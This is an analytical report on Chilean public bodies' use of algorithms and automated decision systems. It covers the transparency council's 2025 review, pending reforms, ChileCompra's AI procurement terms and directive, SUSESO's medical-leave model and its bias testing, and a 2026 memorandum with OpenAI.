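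Six bodies mishandled the request. Fonasa, the pension institute IPS, the electoral service, the Undersecretariat for Education and SUSESO gave incomplete answers, and the Undersecretariat for Healthcare Networks answered late. The Undersecretariat for Public Health arguably belongs on the list too, since it never answered the part of a request that Healthcare Networks had passed on to it.

The science undersecretariat isn't on the list either, although it said it held no documents, agreements or reports on its "open data robot". It said the staff of a minister who left office in March 2022 had developed the system. If this is accurate, the record of how the system was developed was lost because of a change of government, and people can't use their right of access to obtain it.

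Five bodies supplied manuals or criteria for 6 of the 14 systems. Four said they had reports on progress, results or audits. The consumer agency has performance figures for a program that analyses complaints, and the transport undersecretariat publishes results from its analysis of public transport data. IPS has reports on its model for predicting uncollected pensions, but the Council did not publish their contents. The review clearly identifies only one document as an audit, the one from 2018 on the Registry.

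Ten bodies had opened the entry on their websites, but only the Undersecretariat for Social Evaluation, IPS and the insolvency regulator listed any systems there, six in total. The other seven bodies reported none, and five of those belong to the public works ministry. (The review gives six instead of seven in one passage, but its table and conclusions both give seven.) Six of the nine bodies that had confirmed a system in use published nothing in the entry, including the Undersecretariat for Education, which is responsible for the school admission algorithm.

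These figures don't represent the whole state. The Council sent no requests to municipalities and chose bodies that seemed to have systems, so the figure of ten out of 18 doesn't measure how common such systems are. The bodies also had little time to apply the guide. The Recommendations were a year old, but Radio Nuevo Mundo reported the guide's launch only in July 2025, two months before the check. A second review would show whether the bodies that fell short needed more time or were unwilling to comply.

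### Guidance or a legal duty

González Bañados gave several reasons for starting with guidance. Technology changes faster than Congress can amend a law, and a small municipality cannot do as much as a ministry. Publishing more may conflict with protecting personal data, and manuals that nobody understands would not help citizens. A voluntary standard would let the Council see how quickly public bodies adopted it and correct it along the way.

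The argument about capacity is the strongest of these, but it applies mainly to municipalities, which the review did not test. It is weaker for the national health insurer, the electoral service or the education ministry. The argument about speed applies better to rules on how the state may use AI than to rules on disclosure, because questions about what a system is for, what data it uses and where to complain will still make sense when the technology has changed.

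Experts quoted in El Mostrador's *El Estado usa algoritmos que nadie fiscaliza* (2026) object to the lack of transparency, audits and clear responsibility, rather than to the use of algorithms itself. Voluntary guidance does little about this, because a body invites questions if it publishes an entry and faces no penalty if it doesn't. If the entry were part of active transparency, anyone could complain to the Council when it was missing. Colombia already has binding rules under a 2022 decree, cited in the Council's review, that imposes four duties of algorithmic transparency on its public administration.

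The review allows a rough comparison between mandatory and voluntary disclosure, because the same nine bodies faced both. All nine answered the access request, as the law required, and confirmed that they had systems, but six ignored the voluntary website entry. The legal duty worked much less well for details, since five of the nine gave incomplete answers. Nine bodies are very few, but the pattern suggests that a law would reveal which systems exist more reliably than how they work. Revealing how they work would also require the Council to check the answers and the bodies to keep proper records.

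Nor would a law settle what counts as an SDA, unless someone outside the body could overrule its own classification.

### The pending reforms and the planned catalogue

The Council is now asking Congress to add algorithmic transparency to the information that public bodies must publish, a duty it left out in 2024. The request is part of *Una nueva Ley de Transparencia para Chile*, a proposal that the Council's board agreed in September 2025. The Council would set the details by instruction and oversee compliance, and bodies would have a year to prepare. This would largely meet the objection about speed, because the Council could change the fields without going back to Congress.

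President Sebastián Piñera's government introduced the reform bill, number 12.100-07, in August 2018. The lower house approved it with 151 votes in favour, but it then stalled in the Senate. In September 2025 the finance committee had still not discussed government amendments tabled in November 2023. The Council presents its plans for algorithms as a new proposal, so the bill could pass without including them.

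The reform was still pending on 5 December 2026, according to T13's *Presidenta del Consejo para la Transparencia* (2026). María Jaraquemada, who became the Council's president on 29 October, said President Kast had told the Council in April that his government was interested in the project. She also wants the reform to let the Council supervise Congress and the courts, which could make it harder to pass.

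The separate AI bill, Bulletin 16821-19, would regulate riskier uses of AI more strictly. Congress was still debating it in October 2025, when González Bañados wrote that many concerns remained unresolved. Public bodies would need to check how the bill defines AI, because a law limited to AI would probably miss many of the systems that the Council's standard covers. For example, the school admission lottery affects more families than most neural networks do, but it uses fixed rules that aren't learned from data.

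In November 2026 the Council also said it was preparing a public catalogue of AI and automated decision systems, Puranoticia reported. The catalogue doesn't need a vote in Congress. González Bañados had suggested a similar idea a year earlier, a central register that citizens could search without visiting each body's website. If the catalogue only includes what central bodies had published by September 2025, it will start with six systems, far fewer than GobLab's registry. If the Council adds the systems that bodies disclose in reply to its letters and requests, the catalogue could include some that GobLab's conditions for entry exclude.

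## ChileCompra's rules for buying AI

The supplier of a system often knows more about it than the public body that buys it. Unless the contract requires the supplier to hand over documentation, officials may have nothing to publish on a website or send in response to an access request. In 2025, when asked about the program that reviews medical leave, Fonasa named the IT company Sonda as a supplier and said its confidentiality clauses were in the contract. According to the Consejo para la Transparencia, Fonasa provided neither the contract nor the purchase number that would have let inspectors look it up.

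ChileCompra can influence such contracts because it runs Mercado Público, the online platform on which public bodies buy, and writes model conditions and guidance for them, but the bodies choose the suppliers. In an open tender, a body publishes what it wants and how it will score the bids, and any supplier can compete. In a direct award, it picks one supplier and justifies the choice in a formal resolution. Under the older purchasing regulation, it usually also needed three quotes, according to slides by the social security regulator, SUSESO. Outsiders can compare a system bought by tender with the published requirements, but after a direct award they may have little more than the reasons for choosing the supplier.

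### The 2022 standard bidding terms

Standard bidding terms are tender conditions with the legal part already written. ChileCompra drafts the administrative clauses, the Comptroller General (the office that checks the legality of state acts) approves them, and the buyer adds its own requirements in annexes, according to *División Compras Colaborativas* (2024), ChileCompra's slides for municipalities.

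The version for data science and AI came out in December 2022. ChileCompra and GobLab's university wrote it with support from IDB Lab, the innovation arm of the Inter-American Development Bank. OECD's *Formato tipo de bases administrativas para la adquisición de proyectos* says it was meant for projects such as user profiling, fraud detection and predictive models. The drafters had tested their ideas on two purchases, described in Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025). One was a model to help Fonasa direct its inspections and prevent fraud. The other was a system for the Public Defender's Office to measure the quality of the legal services it outsources.

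The terms dealt with intellectual property in the software. A public body that doesn't own the code or the trained model and has no broad licence to them may be unable to change the system, have another firm maintain it or show it to an auditor. A clause on portability and transfer covered data, which a body needs to get back in usable form if it wants to change supplier. Other clauses covered information security, security reviews and the supplier's access to the body's systems.

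The data processing clause was the most detailed. A supplier that handled personal data on the body's behalf had to sign a written contract stating the purpose, the type of data, how long the work would last, and how the supplier would return the data and delete its copies at the end. The supplier's duty of confidentiality had no time limit. The supplier could not use the data for anything else, or pass them to third parties without the body's express authorisation. For sensitive data, such as health records, the body needed either legal authority to process them or the consent of the people concerned. Another clause required the supplier to deliver or securely delete what it held and give up its access when the contract ended.

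The confidentiality clause barred the supplier and its staff from using what they learned on the job for other purposes. Because it bound the supplier, a public body that cites such a clause to refuse a citizen's request is applying it too broadly.

The body could also ask for an independent audit of how the algorithm worked, covering its design, development and implementation. The terms tied this option to cases where the system might disadvantage a group protected by the anti-discrimination law (Law 20.609) or the data protection rules. They did not clearly provide for an audit of a model that performed equally poorly for everyone.

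Sources disagree on which resolution approved the terms. The Council cites Exempt Resolution 277 of 2022, while Universidad de los Andes' *Administrative Basis for the Procurement of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects*, an entry in a Colombian database, cites Resolution 60 of 2022. Both link to the same file on ChileCompra's website, so they refer to the same terms. Resolution 60 seems more likely because standard terms go through the Comptroller's prior review, which "exempt" resolutions skip, but this is an inference from procedure.

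The Comptroller ruled in E370752N23 that public bodies must use standard terms wherever they exist. ChileCompra's standard terms for buying AI were compulsory for about a year, according to Kaye's *When Purchasing AI, Chile’s Social Security and Medical Insurance Agency Grapples* (2024), a case study for the World Privacy Forum. ChileCompra revoked them in December 2023, along with other templates, to adapt them to a reform of the purchasing law. The president had promulgated that reform on 28 November, according to the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Decreto 661* (2025), the new purchasing regulation. The AI terms were therefore no longer in force when ChileCompra reminded municipalities of the Comptroller's rule in January 2024.

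The Colombian database lists the terms as no longer in force, and ChileCompra does not appear to have reissued them. A public body can still copy the clauses into its own tender. In its May 2026 review, the Council recommended Resolution 277 as a model for confidentiality and data processing, but did not mention that ChileCompra had revoked it.

There seems to be no public count of the tenders that used the terms. Kaye identifies two, both run by SUSESO in 2023. The total is probably small because the terms were compulsory only briefly. Romina Garrido of GobLab told the Open Contracting Partnership that many potential bidders, even large ones, did not know the ethical concepts behind the requirements, so her team had to write guides for them.

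### Directive 44

ChileCompra issued Directive 44 the same month it revoked the terms. The directive covers all types of purchase, including direct awards, but it is not binding.

ChileCompra advises public bodies to describe the problem they want to solve, find out what data they have and how good it is, and assess the risks before buying. It says the risk is greater when a system processes people's data or uses that data to make automated decisions. Garrido similarly advises buyers to describe the problem and leave the solution open, so that the purchase doesn't lock them into one technology.

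In its directive, ChileCompra also recommends a knowledge transfer clause that requires the supplier to explain how the system reaches its results, in terms the buyer can understand, so that the public body can explain them to its own staff or to citizens. This addresses the problem of officials who have no explanation to send. However, the body needs someone who can follow the supplier's explanation and put it in plainer words for a patient or a parent, and a small municipality may not have such a person. If the system is a large neural network, even the supplier may be able to describe only the data, the tests and the known weaknesses.

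An algorithmic audit takes place once the model exists. ChileCompra gives it a broader scope than it did in the 2022 terms. The auditor looks for both bias and poor performance, recommends improvements and establishes each party's responsibilities. The directive suggests contract clauses that a buyer can use to allow for such an audit.

ChileCompra published an updated version of its guidance on 12 March 2026. OECD's *Public Procurement Directive No. 44/2026 for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2026) describes it as an expansion of the earlier guidance that takes account of the reformed purchasing law and its regulation. ChileCompra now particularly emphasizes projects that involve personal data, complex technology or automated decisions. It recommends multidisciplinary teams and ethical, legal and technical assessments before the purchase begins. The suggested clauses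 cover algorithmic audits, data protection impact assessments and information security.

Much of this was already in the 2023 version, so the update looks more like a legal realignment with added detail than a policy change. It remains non-binding. The OECD entry's reference to more audits and explainability clauses is only a forecast, made four months after the update's publication.

### SUSESO's model for medical-leave claims

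SUSESO is the last administrative resort for workers whose claim for pay during medical leave has been turned down. Kaye reports that the agency received about 200,000 claims in 2023 and had roughly 80 people to process them. According to Rodrigo Moya, who manages the agency's technology projects, most claimants have low incomes and may need the money for food and bills.

The agency held tender 1607-28-LE23 for a predictive model to speed up these claims. X-Consulting won, and the purchase order of 22 February 2024 was for 55.2 million pesos. ChileCompra had revoked the standard terms by then, but they were compulsory when the companies bid.

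The model uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Such models are often accurate but hard to interpret, because hundreds of trees may contribute to one prediction. Neither Kaye nor the Council specifies what this model predicts, which could be the likely outcome of a claim or only how urgent or complicated it is. Staff at the agency have discussed whether a model should decide claims by itself, and Moya thinks a person should decide them.

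SUSESO told the Council that the contract had clauses on confidentiality and the handling of personal data. The contract also required the supplier to have the model assessed for accuracy, transparency, explainability and bias, and to deliver the results. GobLab helped with these assessments and joined the weekly project meetings, where the team discussed matters such as which variables to train the model on.

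Two of the measures were the statistical parity difference and the disparate impact ratio. Both compare how often two groups get a favourable result:

parity difference = favourable share in group A − favourable share in group B

impact ratio = favourable share in group B ÷ favourable share in group A

In an invented example, the model favours 60 of 100 claims by men and 48 of 100 by women. The difference is 12 percentage points and the ratio is 0.8, below which many testers become concerned. Neither measure accounts for whether the claims deserved to succeed, so a model could score perfectly on both and still reject the wrong people in each group. A tester would also need error rates, such as the miss rate for uncollected pensions. Moya also worries about colleagues treating a low bias score as a reason to remove people from the decision.

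He also found the terms themselves rigid, and thought they gave price and competition too much weight compared with a bidder's experience of data protection, reducing bias and making models explainable. They contained no guidance on how to divide the work between officials and the model. But he credited them with forcing suppliers to analyse and document impacts. They also helped him convince the agency's finance staff that these things mattered, and pushed him to spend time on them himself despite his deadlines.

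When the Council's inspectors asked in 2025, SUSESO supplied the tender number, supplier, price and budget line. It apparently refused to supply one of the model's two manuals, though the review is inconsistent about which one.

The review is also unclear on evaluations. According to the annex, SUSESO said it had no results or audit reports for either system, but according to the main text, it said that results were in X-Consulting's final report on putting the predictive models into use, and did not attach that report. At least one document with results therefore seems to exist. The purchasing terms appear to have gotten information from the supplier to the buyer, but the public still hasn't seen the bias scores.

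### Purchases outside the terms

Four of the bodies in the Council's review gave details of five contracts with outside suppliers.

| Body and system | Method | Supplier | Million pesos |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUSESO, medical-leave claims | Tender | X-Consulting | 55.2 |
| SUSESO, maternity benefits | Tender | BinaryBag consortium | 729.0 (covers 15 systems) |
| Electoral service, assigning polling places | Direct award | ESRI Chile | 102.6 |
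| Undersecretariat for Transport, public transport data | Direct award | Institute of Complex Engineering Systems (ISCI), University of Chile | 357.2 |
| Undersecretariat for Education, school admission | Direct award | University of Chile | 121.3 |

The medical-leave model is the cheapest of the five and the only one known to have been bought under the AI terms. SUSESO's other tender was for general maintenance of its information systems. The three direct awards total about 581 million pesos, more than ten times the price of the medical-leave model.

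The AI terms could not have applied to those three contracts, because standard terms are a form of tender. The dates also rule them out, since the transport contract, from 2019, predates the terms and the other two are from 2025, after the terms were revoked. Only Directive 44 was available for those two, and only as advice. Under the law reproduced in ACHM's *Ley 19.886* (2025), the electoral service follows its own internal rules, while other bodies follow the purchasing regulation and ChileCompra's binding instructions. Even a compulsory version of the directive might therefore not apply to it.

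A direct award can be reasonable. The electoral service was renewing its use of ArcGIS, a commercial mapping program, and few teams may know the school admission algorithm well enough to work on it. But the education contract, which the ministry approved on 25 August 2025, three weeks before the inspectors' request, is for the "evaluation and adaptation" of the algorithm. The same university faculty is therefore both assessing and altering the algorithm, so its assessment is less independent than the audit that the 2022 terms allowed for.

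Some systems involve no purchase. The pension institute's model for uncollected pensions is based on a cooperation agreement with GobLab, so no tender conditions applied to it.

Two education tenders suggest that the audit clause can spread without being mandatory. The Organisation of Ibero-American States (OEI), an intergovernmental body, ran both in Chile. OEI's *Términos de referencia* (2025) is for an AI platform for the school regulator, and OEI's *Términos de referencia* (2026) is for using AI to handle complaints about schools. Both include an algorithmic audit clause in the contract conditions, and the 2026 tender also has a section on responsible AI. ChileCompra's rules don't bind an international organisation, so the drafters presumably chose to include these terms. An audit clause only allows the buyer to have an audit done, though, and somebody still has to order one and publish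 the result.

### The agreement with OpenAI

In November 2026 the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, travelled to the United States and signed a memorandum of understanding with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The first stage is free, but public bodies will have to pay to develop specific projects, according to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026).

According to El Español's *OpenAI y Chile firman un acuerdo* (2026), the memorandum covers advice, staff training, support for startups and the use of AI in the ministry's own administrative processes, possibly with OpenAI's help in introducing new models. 24 Horas' *Chile y OpenAI sellan inédito acuerdo en Latinoamérica para modernizar servicios públicos* (2026) lists its wider stated aims as faster paperwork, data protection, and solutions in health and services to citizens. Cooperativa's *Datos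 estatales* (2026) reports that the agreement doesn't give OpenAI access to state databases and leaves questions about data to future contracts.

Critics have sometimes described the memorandum as a deal on social services. In *Automatización y servicios sociales* (2026), a letter to the news site CIPER, the political scientist Diego Leiva recalls Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically sent out more than 470,000 demands to repay supposed overpayments, many of them wrong. He also cites a newer Australian tool that underestimated the support older people needed. Leiva acknowledges that Robodebt did not use AI. His examples are about computers deciding who gets or owes money, and nothing published about the memorandum shows that it covers such decisions. He has a stronger case when he objects that the government negotiated in private, without a debate in public or in Congress.

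Other critics worry about dependence on one company. A column in El Mostrador, *OpenAI en Chile* (2026), warns that the hurry to modernise the state could give a corporation too much influence over priorities that should be decided publicly. The researcher Claudia López told Cooperativa that later contracts could concentrate citizens' information in a single supplier. According to Cooperativa's *Gobierno volvió a defender el acuerdo con OpenAI* (2026), Lincolao replied that setting security and fundamental rights against innovation was a "false dilemma", and the government said that fear must not paralyse the country. That answers people who oppose any use of AI, but not the more specific critics, who were asking how the state will choose its suppliers.

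ChileCompra's rules probably don't apply to the free stage, because the purchasing law covers paid contracts. They would apply to the paid projects, but by then officials may have learned to use OpenAI's products and planned their projects around them. That would make it easier to justify a direct award or to write a tender that suits one bidder. This reverses the order in Directive 44, where the buyer starts with a problem and then looks for a supplier. The ministry could reasonably reply that training doesn't commit anyone to buy, and that it can still hold an open tender.

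Other guidance will apply sooner to officials who start using the tools. In a December 2023 circular, the science ministry told public bodies to inform citizens about the AI tools they use to provide services or support decisions.

López is concerned about the terms of the later contracts. The revoked 2022 terms would have addressed part of this concern, because they barred suppliers from using the state's personal data for their own purposes and required them to return and delete the data when the contract ended. Under ChileCompra's current rules, each buyer would have to choose to include those conditions.
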